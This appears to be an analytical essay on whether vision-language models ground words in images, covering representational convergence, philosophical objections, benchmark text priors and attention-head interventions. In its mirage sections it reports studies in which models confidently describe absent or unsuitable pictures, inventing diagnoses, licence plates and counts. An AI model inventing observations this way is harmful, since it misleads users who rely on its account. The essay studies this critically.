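A text-only model's resemblance to a vision model also depends on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) had the text-only model Qwen3-32B continue each caption for 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) and averaged its internal states over those tokens. Including the cue "see" in the prompt raised the model's neighbour overlap with a vision encoder and lowered its overlap with an audio encoder, while "hear" did the reverse.

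One caption was just the name of a dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without a cue, Qwen3 wrote about Thailand and nearby countries, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue "see", it wrote about fried rice, omelette and sauce, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food, as they were for the vision encoder.

Overlap fell when Wang and colleagues stripped the sensory words from the model's text, and also when they added ten random visual words to each caption, so the details had to suit the scene. In another experiment, a smaller Qwen3 model used only written captions to answer 2,334 yes-or-no questions about pictures. Asking it to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%.

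Qwen3 described what such a dish usually looks like, and its description would have included an omelette even if the cook had left it out. None of this is perceiving a scene, despite the paper's title. The experiments do show that a text-only model can move closer to a vision encoder without receiving any picture, so this closeness cannot be used to test for perception.

Training on pictures added little to models' scores on questions about the senses in one study. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions and asked them in words only, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin or what shape results from folding a rectangle in half. In four comparisons between a text-only model and a multimodal model built on it, the multimodal model scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average.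 The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69%, compared with 86% for people.

Those models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The differences between the senses are more informative. The text-only Qwen2-7B correctly answered 73% of the questions about sound, touch, taste and smell, but only 40% of the visual ones. It had no senses, so the gap must come from the questions and from what people write. Many of the visual questions required imagining a shape being rotated, whereas people often write that lemons are sour. A good score on taste questions doesn't show that a model has tasted anything, and good scores on visual questions should be treated with the same caution.

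### Does the agreement hold up?

Since 2024, researchers have disputed how much vision and language models converge. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) supports convergence and reports that what the models share reflects subtle distinctions that people also make. Two studies from 2026 found problems with the measurements.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike by chance. Representing each input with a longer list of numbers raises some similarity scores even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers, so models with more layers have more chances to score high by luck. To correct for these effects, Gröger, Wen and Brbić shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions 200 times, repeated the whole procedure each time, including the choice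 of layers, and counted only similarity above the shuffled scores.

After the correction, the correlation between one measure of overall similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that the models increasingly agree on which items are near each other, but not on how far apart they are. Later, *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) pointed out that neighbour overlap does not constrain distances, and *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that agreement weakens as the test demands a closer match in similarity.

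Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a photograph of a car may have few other cars near it, so a vision model and a language model pick the same ones for lack of alternatives. When the collection was enlarged to 15 million pictures, the score for 10 neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from more than one shared neighbour per picture to about one for every 12 pictures. Two vision models, or two language models, still agreed well in the larger collections, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62, so the size of the collection does not by itself explain the fall.

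When a collection contains more cars, a vision model may match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches its caption to one about the same make. Both matches are sensible, and captions of more than 100 to 250 words did little to make the matches agree. Agreement stayed stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, to 1% of all the items. Text and pictures therefore seem to lead models to similar broad categories but different arrangements within them. Blind people's knowledge of animal sizes and BERT's clusters of colours had much the same limit.

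The broad agreement is nevertheless close enough that a text-only model's representations can be used to alter a multimodal model's description of an image. For each word, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found the change to a model's internal numbers that most raises its tendency to output that word. They then fitted a rotation to map these changes from language models to the multimodal model Qwen3-VL, using 1,446 words and leaving out the ones they planned to test. In one test, they took the difference between the changes for "elephant" and "dog" in a text-only model, rotated it, and added it to the visual tokens for one of two dog photographs placed side by side. Qwen3-VL then reported an elephant in that half of the picture and a dog in the other. Across such tests, it named the new object in the altered half 92% of the time.

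Qwen3-VL had trained on pictures paired with text, so they repeated the test on image classifiers that had never trained on text. Rotated changes from language models still worked, but they had only about a quarter of the effect of the classifier's own changes. These classifiers had still learned 1,000 categories drawn up by people. Encoders trained on pictures without categories showed no such agreement with language models, which makes it more likely that human categories explain part of the convergence.

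### Which one is the cube?

All these comparisons relied on pairings that people supplied. Li and colleagues fitted their rotations on known pairs, as did Murphy and Brostow, and Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures. Similarity alone can connect words to things only if it works without such pairings.

Suppose a vision model represents a cube and a sphere, and a language model has two words, a and b, which we don't know how to translate. In each model, the distance between the two items is 4. Matching a with the cube and b with the sphere fits perfectly, but so does swapping them, because distance is the same in both directions. We therefore can't determine from similarity alone which word means "cube".

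A third object can break the tie:

| Objects | Distance | Words | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cube and cylinder | 2 | a and b | 2 |
| Cylinder and sphere | 3 | b and c | 3 |
| Cube and sphere | 4 | a and c | 4 |

There are six ways to match three words with three objects. The cube is the only object with distances of 2 and 4 to the others, and *a* is the only word with those distances, so *a* must go with the cube. By the same reasoning, *b* goes with the cylinder and *c* with the sphere. In each of the other five matchings, at least two distances disagree.

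This works only because the distances are all different. If they were 2, 3 and 3, two matchings would fit, and if they were all equal, all six would. The eight compass directions are evenly spaced round a circle, so 16 matchings preserve every distance: eight rotations and eight reflections. Learning which way is north leaves two, because east and west could still be swapped. Learning which way is east leaves only one. A couple of examples in a prompt like Patel and Pavlick's can therefore rule out many wrong matchings.

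The distances must also match closely. Suppose the language model puts b and c 3.6 apart and a and c 3.4 apart, with a and b still 2 apart. The correct matching then has a total squared error of (3.6 − 3)² + (3.4 − 4)² = 0.72. Swapping the cube and the cylinder gives (3.6 − 4)² + (3.4 − 3)² = 0.32, so the wrong matching now fits best. Distances in real models differ by more than this, though having many objects gives a matching method more distances to compare. Researchers have matched pictures to words without known pairs in collections of about 100 categories, but Koepke and colleagues argue that such results do not extend to large, realistic collections.

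### Newman's objection

Even a unique match would leave a deeper problem, which the mathematician Max Newman raised in 1928. Bertrand Russell had argued that we learn only the structure of the physical world from perception, meaning how things are related but not what the things or relations are like. Newman replied that this would be almost no knowledge at all, because given enough things of any kind, one can always define relations among them with the required structure. So if we know only that such relations exist, we know only how many things there are.

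If we assign the numbers 2, 3 and 4 to the three possible pairs of three coins, the words a, b and c match the coins as perfectly as they matched the solids. The matching picked out the cube only because we had already decided to compare the words with those solids and to let "distance" mean difference in appearance, and the numbers don't determine either decision.

One fair reply is that the relation among the coins is contrived, while looking alike is a real relation between solids. But this reply goes beyond structure, because it specifies which relation the numbers have to describe. Anyone who explains reference by similarity also needs to explain why a model's numbers are about how solids look. For a vision encoder, part of the explanation could be that light from solids causes its internal states. For a text-only model, it could be that the people who wrote its training text had seen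 cubes.

Causes alone may not be enough either, because of the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, note that matching patterns of similarity cannot solve it. Two models that both respond to dark cows as they do to horses could match perfectly. Landau and Keren argue that researchers should look at what an internal state does for the rest of the model, a view close to the functional theories discussed above.

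Newman's objection is less of a problem for the historical theory of reference, which never relied on similarity. A person born blind can refer to red by using the word as other people do, even with no idea that red is closer to orange than to green. Learning the whole colour circle would tell them much more about red. But if they then gained sight and saw a red cube and a green one, they might still have to ask which was which.

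## Does a model use the picture it is given?

A language model can learn from text alone that ripe bananas are yellow, so a multimodal model that answers "yellow" about a photograph of one may not have needed the photograph. A tester can check by withholding the picture and seeing whether the answer changes. The tester can also alter the picture so that it contradicts what people usually write, for example by giving a chicken a third leg.

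### Answering without a picture

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them to models with no picture attached. Each question was worded as if a picture were attached. One, for example, asked the model to name the fracture "visible in this chest X-ray". GPT-5 then checked every reply for a mention of the missing image or any sign of uncertainty, and a reply with neither counted as a mirage.

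Every leading model in the study, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, produced mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Many of these mirages were specific. For the same missing tissue slide, GPT-5 described kidney tissue and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave the registration number of a Texas car and counted 98 people in a crowd.

The rate depends heavily on the prompt. When the researchers added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. The companies' own chat apps detected the missing picture more often, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one removed this advantage. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* reports a much lower rate. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini gave about 11,700 responses to medical questions.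 They declined to answer in 82% of them because they had no image, and invented a diagnosis in the other 18%. Both studies used the same families of models, so much of the difference probably comes from the prompts and from what each study counted.

Some later tests supplied an unsuitable picture, which addresses the objection that the models were only going along with a question that falsely implied there was a picture. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models each question with the right picture, a wrong picture of the same kind, a wrong picture of another kind, and a black rectangle. They report answers given despite an unsuitable picture as a share of all inputs. Since a quarter of the inputs had the right picture, multiplying by 4/3 gives the rate for unsuitable pictures alone. GPT-5.4's rate is 72.6% × 4/3, or about 97%.

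| Model | Answered despite an unsuitable picture | Called an unsuitable picture suitable, when asked to classify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Kimi K3 | 92% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |

The right-hand column comes from a second prompt, which asked the model to classify the picture as related to the question, unrelated or blank. These models therefore processed enough of the picture to usually detect that it was unsuitable, but they still answered the question under the ordinary prompt.

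The middle column probably overstates the problem, because the judge looked only for signs of uncertainty. A model that received a photograph of a dog with a question about an X-ray would be marked down even if it accurately described the dog. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, used a judge that also received a caption of the picture. Across ten smaller open models, mirage rates ranged from 45% to 88% with this judge, compared with 70% to 98% with a judge that read only the reply. Both judges still flagged too many replies compared with human labels.

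A mirage is hard to recognise from the reply alone. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between models' descriptions of absent pictures and of real ones, or between their written reasoning in the two cases. *Mirage Probes* (2026) instead tries to predict mirages from the model's internal states.

### How much of a score comes from the words?

Asadi and colleagues next ran six standard picture tests with the pictures left out. They gave each model a mirage score, which is its accuracy without the pictures divided by its accuracy with them. Four models averaged 70% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* concludes that the pictures contributed only the remaining 20% to 30%.

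This does not follow, because lucky guesses also raise the mirage score. One of the six tests, VQA-RAD, used yes-or-no questions about radiology. A model that learned nothing from the words would still get half of them right. If it scored 70% with the pictures, its mirage score would be 50/70, or 71%.

The same problem affects multiple-choice exams. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, GPT-5.1 answered 48% of the questions correctly without pictures (829 of 1,730) and 76% with them, so the pictures added 28 points. The version in the study had four options per question, so guessing would earn 25 points. That leaves 23 points for the words, less than the pictures added. If the scores were the same with ten options, guessing would account for only 10 points and the words would contribute 38, more than the pictures.

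The study gives enough figures to repeat the calculation for three models on three exams. The other two exams, MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) and MicroVQA (microscopy), have five options per question, so guessing would earn 20 points.

| Exam | Model | Without pictures | Without pictures, minus chance | With pictures | Added by pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 48 | 23 | 76 | 28 |
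| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 25 | 68 | 18 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 45 | 20 | 81 | 36 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 44 | 24 | 66 | 22 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 29 | 66 | 17 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 18 | 78 | 40 |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 44 | 24 | 62 | 18 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45 | 25 | 64 | 19 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32 | 12 | 69 | 37 |

Asadi and colleagues state that accuracy without pictures exceeded the gain from pictures in every case they tested. This does not hold in their counts for Gemini 3 Pro on the medical and microscopy exams, even before subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing, perhaps because the counts come from a separate run. After that subtraction, the words contributed more than the pictures in five of the nine cases. The pictures contributed more in the other four, including all three exams for Gemini 3 Pro.

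Newer models show how much the balance depends on the test. Ahmed and colleagues gave 4,751 questions to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without pictures. These are average scores for some of the ten sets of questions:

| Questions about | Without pictures | With pictures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scanned documents | 12% | 89% |
| Text in photographs | 9% | 84% |
| Chest X-rays (VQA-RAD) | 31% | 67% |
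| Chest X-rays (ReXVQA) | 61% | 74% |
| Microscopy (MicroVQA) | 57% | 60% |

A model can't read the total on an invoice without seeing the invoice, so the first two rows are good evidence that these models use pictures. The pictures added 36 points on one set of chest X-rays but only 13 on the other. Every ReXVQA question was multiple choice, while VQA-RAD mixed yes-or-no and open questions. The small gain on MicroVQA may partly reflect a set-up that limited most models to short answers. The models in the earlier study could reason at length, and they gained 18 points or more.

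Asadi and colleagues used ReXVQA to build what they called a super-guesser. They took a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters, released about nine months before the test, and trained it on 100,000 of the public practice questions with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, it beat every leading multimodal model and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This is strong evidence against ReXVQA as a test of vision. It is weaker evidence about radiologists, who had not practised on 100,000 questions written in the same style. In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, the AI critic Marcus took the study to mean that jobs requiring visual understanding are probably safe until researchers develop entirely new techniques. His conclusion goes well beyond the results. Asadi and colleagues deny claiming that models never use images, and their figures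 show pictures adding as much as 40 points.

The researchers also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Its accuracy fell on all three exams. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and the same in two. If the subjects were independent, a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about once in 1,000 times. The researchers infer that a model has two ways of working without a picture, and that it exploits hidden patterns in the questions only when it proceeds as if the picture were there. But the instruction also told the model to write out its reason, so the experiment changed two things at once.

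A model's text prior varies with the prompt. A tester who measures it by asking the model to guess may underestimate how much the words contribute under the ordinary prompt. Even naming the test in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without pictures.

### Removing the questions that words can answer

A model that can answer without a picture may still use the picture when it has one. Someone who knows that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris can also recognise it in a photograph, and a correct answer does not show whether they relied on memory or on the photograph. The informative questions are those a model would get wrong if it relied on the words alone.

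Asadi and colleagues proposed a cleaning method, B-Clean, which tests every model in a comparison without the pictures and removes each question that any of them answers correctly. In a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 75% of the questions in MMMU-Pro, 74% in MedXpertQA-MM and 77% in MicroVQA.

Many of those questions may have had nothing wrong with them. If three models guessed independently among four options, the chance that at least one would be right is

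1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64 ≈ 58%

so B-Clean would remove more than half of a test on which the words gave no help at all. With five options it would remove 49%.

Models know some answers from the words alone, so guessing doesn't explain their whole score. GPT-5.1's 48% on MMMU-Pro is the expected score if it knew 31% of the answers and guessed the rest. The same calculation gives 33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 26% for Gemini 3 Pro. Suppose that the answers the three models knew overlapped as much as possible. Together they would then know 33% of the answers, and lucky guesses would remove 58% of the remaining questions, or another 39% of the exam. The total would be 72%, close to the 75% that B-Clean actually removed. On these assumptions, lucky guesses account for more than half of the removed questions.

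Ahmed and colleagues checked the rule with their five models. It flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions, fewer than the 70% it would have flagged if all five had guessed. This does not show that the models did worse than guessing, because some declined to answer, and GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of all the questions without pictures. Scores on the MMMU-Pro questions were also implausibly low, at 10% even with pictures, probably because the length limit cut answers short. With MMMU-Pro excluded, the rule flagged about 70%, compared with about 68% expected from guessing. The rule flagged only 17.5% of open questions, where a guess has little chance of being right.

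Losing questions at random makes a test smaller but not unfair. However, a model's guesses may not be random, which is a more serious problem. Suppose a model tends to choose option C when it is unsure. B-Clean keeps a question only if the model answered it wrong without the picture, so if the model chose C then and chooses C again with the picture, it will be wrong again. This could explain why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the cleaned MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from guessing. But only 240 questions remained, and getting 37 right instead of 48 could also be bad luck.

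The result is much clearer on the cleaned MMMU-Pro, where all three models had failed each of the 428 remaining questions without the picture but scored between 67% and 73% with it. Neither guessing nor the text prior could produce scores that high, so the models must have used the pictures.

### Why training lets a model ignore the picture

Ahmed and colleagues trace mirages to the way models learn. One half of their explanation is that, as noted earlier, training does little to make a model use the picture when the question gives the answer away. Suppose the words alone determine the answer in 90 questions out of 100, and in the other ten the picture is needed to choose between two equally likely words. A model that ignored every picture would have an average surprisal only 0.1 bits higher than one that used them.

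The other half of their explanation is that ordinary training includes no questions with a missing or unsuitable picture, so nothing teaches the model to decline. They suggest that it answers as if it had received a typical picture for that question. This would fit an experiment where Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images without supplying them, 200 times for each of five kinds of image. It reported disease more often than it reported a normal result or made no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanomas. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something wrong, so a typical picture in the training data may well show disease.

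To test their account, Ahmed and colleagues further trained the small model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different mixtures of pictures. The correct response to each unsuitable picture was to decline.

| Further training on | Mirages on blank pictures | Mirages on wrong pictures of the same kind | Mirages on wrong pictures of another kind | Right pictures declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 72% | 37% | 25% | 2% |
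| Right pictures only | 100% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Right and blank pictures | 0% | 92% | 92% | 0% |
| Right, blank and both kinds of wrong picture | 0% | 17% | 1% | 22% |

More training on ordinary questions made the model much worse, as the theory would predict. Adding blank pictures to the training stopped it from answering questions about blank pictures, but it still answered 92% of the questions that came with a wrong picture. It had apparently learned to recognize blank pictures, but not to tell whether a picture suited the question. The full mixture worked best, but the model then declined more than a fifth of the questions that had the right picture.

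Knowing when to decline is also a separate skill from reading a suitable picture correctly. With the full method, which adds an earlier training stage, the model's accuracy on HallusionBench, a test of visual dependence, went from 56.2% to 56.7%, a change well within sampling error.

### A chicken with three legs

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested models on pictures that contradict common knowledge. They used image generators and ordinary code to make pictures of birds with three legs, mammals with five, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and flags, chessboards and other familiar things with something added or missing. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly, but they averaged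 17% on the altered pictures and 1% on the altered birds.

The perfect scores show that the models knew these animals and logos, but not that they could count. A model that recognised a chicken and gave the usual number of legs would get full marks without counting, so its failure on the altered picture might just show that it counts badly.

The pattern of mistakes makes that less likely. About 91% of the errors, or 76% of all answers, were the ones Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge. A model that often miscounted by one would sometimes say that a three-legged bird had four legs rather than two. A better control would be an unfamiliar object with the same number of parts, such as an invented machine with three legs, because there is no common knowledge about how many legs it should have.

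Two other changes to the pictures suggest that poor counting alone does not explain the errors. Removing the background nearly doubled accuracy, adding 21 points, so the models could get more from these pictures than they usually did. Writing the subject's name on the picture, such as "Adidas" on a four-striped logo, lowered accuracy by 2 to 6 points. Telling the models to rely only on details in the image raised accuracy by about 2 points.

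The models did use these pictures. The question about legs does not name the animal, so a model could answer "two" for a bird and "four" for a dog only by recognising the animal. It then gave the number of legs that kind of animal usually has. A tester who swapped the bird for a dog would see the answer change and might wrongly conclude that the model was counting legs. It takes a bird with a third leg to show that the model was not counting, because the answer is still "two".

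The optical illusions in the test gave a similar result. Vo and colleagues mixed classic illusions, such as two equal circles that look unequal, with altered versions in which the circles really differ. The models scored at about chance. A model that always gave the textbook answer would also score 50% on an even mixture, since it would get every original right and every altered version wrong.

Models scored higher on earlier tests of text priors, with GPT-4o reaching 89% on VLind-Bench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 70% on ViLP. Vo and colleagues point out that those tests put misleading statements in the prompt, which makes it hard to know whether the words or the picture caused an error. VLind-Bench also uses yes-or-no questions, on which a model can score 50% by guessing.

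Bias can also come from the picture. For one set of altered pictures, Vo and colleagues invented grids of dots or tally marks that followed a regular pattern except in one cell. Because the grids were new, the models could not have learned from text what that cell should contain, but they often answered as if it followed the pattern. A low text prior therefore does not guarantee that a model has examined the relevant part of the picture.

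### Puzzles that words help little with

In *Baby Vision*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to design a test in which words would give a model no help. Starting from children's textbooks and tests of visual development, they collected 388 puzzles, such as mazes, shadows to match and stacks of blocks to count. They rejected pictures that required much reading or cultural knowledge, and kept a question only if two experts agreed on the answer and the visual reasoning behind it. About a third of the questions were multiple choice, and the rest were open-ended.

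| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following curves through crossings | 100% | 83.3% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% | 8.3% |
| Counting blocks in three dimensions | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| Finding two identical figures | 80% | 14.7% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Logical patterns | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% | 19.1% |
| All 388 puzzles | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% | 14.2% |

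Chen and colleagues also gave 20 of the puzzles to groups of children. Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the average three-year-old but scored about 20 percentage points below the six-year-olds. That gap is only about four puzzles, and all the children came from one school.

Gemini 3 Pro must have used the pictures, because it could not have solved half of these puzzles from the words alone. Its failures show how much it missed in the pictures, which a high score without pictures cannot show. The same model also gained the most from pictures on all three exams in the earlier table.

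Chen and colleagues think the models fail because they turn shapes into words. In their view, a person can see that a piece fits a gap, but a model has to describe both outlines, and the description leaves out the exact curve. As evidence, they cite written reasoning in which the models describe shapes at length and then pick the wrong piece. This is weak evidence, since models also write detailed visual reasoning about pictures they never received. The vision encoder may instead lose the curve before the language model can describe it.

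If words were the main obstacle, letting a model draw its answer might help. Chen and colleagues tried this with 280 of the puzzles and three image generators. The best generator solved 18%, and none solved any mazes. However, the generators were different models with their own weaknesses, so words could still be the main obstacle.

Scores from January 2026 may be well below what current models can do. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 still answered questions without a suitable picture, and in tests by Ahmed and colleagues, the pictures still added almost nothing to scores on some medical exams.

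### Passing with the wrong feature

If a newer model scored 100% on the altered animals, it might still not be counting legs. Every altered bird has three legs and every altered mammal has five, so a model could get full marks by noticing that the picture looks edited and adding one to the usual number. Such a model would use the picture and overcome its text prior, but it would be responding to signs of editing instead of the number of legs shown.

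A tester could catch it by adding pictures of animals with the usual number of legs, edited in the same way so that they have the same telltale marks, and pictures of birds with four legs.

| Picture | Counts the legs | Gives the usual number | Adds one if the picture looks edited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary bird, unedited | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bird with three legs | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Edited bird with two legs | 2 | 2 | 3 |
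| Bird with four legs | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Even all four pictures would not rule out every shortcut. For example, a model might respond to the total length of the legs, which usually increases with their number. To rule this one out, the tester would need pictures of birds with four short legs and birds with two long ones.

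## Does anything inside the model tie a word to the thing seen?

Editing a picture, for example by repainting a cube or giving a bird a third leg, shows what a model's answer depends on, but not how the picture affects the word. Researchers with access to the model's internals can look for the parts that carry information from the picture to the word, switch them off, and check whether the model gets worse at predicting the word. Wu and colleagues did this with small models they trained from scratch.

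### Two tokens for every word

Wu and colleagues trained their first models on CHILDES, a collection of transcripts of conversations with young children. The transcripts include notes about what was happening as well as what people said. The researchers gave every word two entries in the model's vocabulary, one for the notes and one for speech. Before training, the two entries for "book" were as unrelated as "book" and "elephant", so the model could link them only by learning from the transcripts.

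The test used 100 common nouns, with ten short contexts for each. In one, a note records that the child asked for a new book, and the child then says "I love this". The model has to predict the next word. The researchers then replaced "book" in the note with each of the other 99 nouns and measured how the probability of the spoken "book" changed. For a single comparison, the grounding information gain is

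gain = log [ P(spoken "book" | note about a book) / P(spoken "book" | note about something else) ]

If a word's probability is 0.08 with the matching note and 0.01 with a mismatching one, the ratio is 8 and the gain is 3 bits (2.08 in natural logarithms). The word's surprisal is 3.64 bits with the matching note and 6.64 bits with the mismatching one. A word's overall gain is the average of 990 such comparisons.

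Even with a gain of 3 bits, the model may well prefer another word, since "book" has a probability of only 0.08. The gain also combines two effects. Suppose that "book" would have a probability of 0.04 if the note mentioned no object. The matching note then adds only 1 bit, and the other 2 bits arise because a note about a toy makes "toy" more likely and "book" less likely. In the actual results, surprisal with mismatching notes levelled off early in training while surprisal with matching notes kept falling, so the later growth in the gain came from the matching notes.

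Gains appeared in Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and in a newer design called Mamba-2, but barely in LSTMs, an older design trained on the same data. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to an LSTM's inability to look up an earlier item by its content.

### Does co-occurrence explain the gain?

A model might only have memorised which notes and spoken words tend to appear together. To test this, Wu and colleagues counted how many 512-token stretches of the training text contained both forms of each noun. They then fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of this count to the noun's gain. The R² of the fit is the share of the variation in gain across nouns that the counts explain.

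In the Transformers and Mamba-2, R² rose sharply early in training and then fell, while the gain kept rising. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied on co-occurrence at first and on something richer later.

A learner that only counted could produce the same pattern. If its gain for each noun grew with the number of stretches it had seen containing both forms, up to a maximum of about 3, it would master common nouns before rare ones.

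| Stretches containing both forms | Gain early in training | Gain late in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0 | 2.9 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.9 |
| **Average gain** | 1 | about 3 |
| **R²** | 1 | 0 |

By the end, the learner has mastered all three nouns, so the counts no longer explain the small differences that remain, even though it learned every link from co-occurrence. Something similar could have happened in the real models if their gains for common nouns levelled off while rarer nouns caught up.

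The counts also ignore order and distance. A stretch of 512 tokens can cover a long exchange, and a note counts the same whether it came just before the spoken word or hundreds of tokens after it. Counts that included order and distance might explain more of the gain, so the falling R² is evidence against one simple kind of correlation but only weak evidence against correlation in general.

### Switching off the heads that carry the scene

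The intervention is stronger evidence. Each layer of a Transformer contains several attention heads, which copy information from some positions in the sequence to others. Wu and colleagues estimated how much each attention link affected the model's error on the spoken word. They defined aggregate heads as those in which at least 30% of this influence ran from the noun in the note to the position just before the spoken word. They then set the output of those heads to zero and, as a control, did the same to an equal number of random heads in the same layers.

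| Training step | Average number of heads switched off | Surprisal, all heads on | Aggregate heads off | Random heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5,000 | 2.3 | 6.38 | 6.51 | 6.39 |
| 10,000 | 5.1 | 5.30 | 5.86 | 5.29 |
| 20,000 | 6.7 | 4.77 | 5.62 | 4.76 |

If the reported values use natural logarithms, as is usual in such software, switching off about seven heads cut the word's typical probability by more than half, from 0.85% to 0.36%. Switching off random heads made almost no difference. The aggregate heads were mostly in layers 7 and 8 of 12, and the researchers could also begin to read the right word off the model's internal states from about layer 7.

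Wu and colleagues used the same measure of influence to find a second group, the "gather" heads, which collect information at the noun's position in the note but do not pass it on to the spoken word. Switching these off did no harm (surprisal was 4.69), so being chosen by this measure is not enough to make a head matter. This helps to answer the concern that the result was built in because the method for choosing heads already used the model's error on the word.

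However, the table gives the word's surprisal, not the gain. If the aggregate heads help to predict nouns regardless of what the note mentions, the intervention would raise surprisal with mismatching notes too, and the gain might hardly change. Repeating the intervention with mismatching notes would show whether this happens.

### From written notes to pictures

The notes about the scene are themselves words, so a model that links "book" in a note to "book" in speech has learned something like translation, which the learner with Harnad's Chinese dictionary could also do. Wu and colleagues accept that these experiments can be viewed as studies of "symbol binding", or how symbols become connected to each other.

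They therefore trained more models on questions and answers about photographs, with image patches from DINOv2 in place of the notes. For the mismatching condition, an image generator repainted the region containing the object and left the rest unchanged. This is a good control because the background cannot account for the gain.

The results followed the same pattern, but the gain was smaller. The researchers looked for heads in which at least 70% of the influence from the image came from patches within the object's outline box, and found about 34 on average. Switching these off raised surprisal from 7.69 to 8.96, while switching off random heads raised it to 8.11. The difference of 0.85 is about the same as with the notes, but it took five times as many heads. With a stricter threshold of 90%, about 13 heads qualified, and the difference was 0.53 (8.40 with those heads off, 7.87 with random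 heads off). These models were also far from naming objects reliably, since a surprisal of 7.69, again assuming natural logarithms, means a typical probability of about 1 in 2,200 for the right word.

### Is this grounding or mere correlation?

Wu and colleagues present their method as a way to tell when models "genuinely tie symbols to meaning rather than mere correlations". I think this claims too much. The intervention shows that certain heads affect the word, which measuring where the heads attend could not show. But a part of a model can causally affect the answer and still carry a misleading correlation.

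Suppose one model uses shape to recognise a red cube and another uses colour. If a tester replaces the cube in the picture with a blue sphere, the probability of "cube" falls in both models, so both have a large gain. Both could also have heads that carry information from the object's patches to the word, and switching those heads off would raise the surprisal of "cube" in either model. The tests establish that the word depends on the right part of the picture, but not whether it depends on shape or colour.

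A different intervention could tell the two models apart. The tester runs the model on a blue cube and records the output of the relevant heads, then runs it on a red cube, replacing the heads' output with the recorded output. If the heads carry shape, the answer stays "cube", because both objects are cubes. If the heads carry colour, the answer changes to "sphere".

### Twenty heads in full-size models

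Wu and colleagues examined only one full-size model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, and only as a case study. They found many heads that seemed to move information from objects to words but did not switch them off. The study was difficult because LLaVA's image encoder, unlike DINOv2, had trained on captions, and because large models may store information about the whole picture in patches outside the object.

Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, did intervene in eleven models. Their main task was to draw a box around the object a phrase describes. An answer counted as correct if the overlap between the model's box and the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered. They ranked heads by how much attention went from the model's output to the patches inside the true box, then switched off the top 20, which made up at most 2.6% of all heads in the four models they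 studied most closely.

| Model | All heads on | Top 20 heads off | 20 random heads off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.1% | 7.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.3% | 20.4% | 91.1% |
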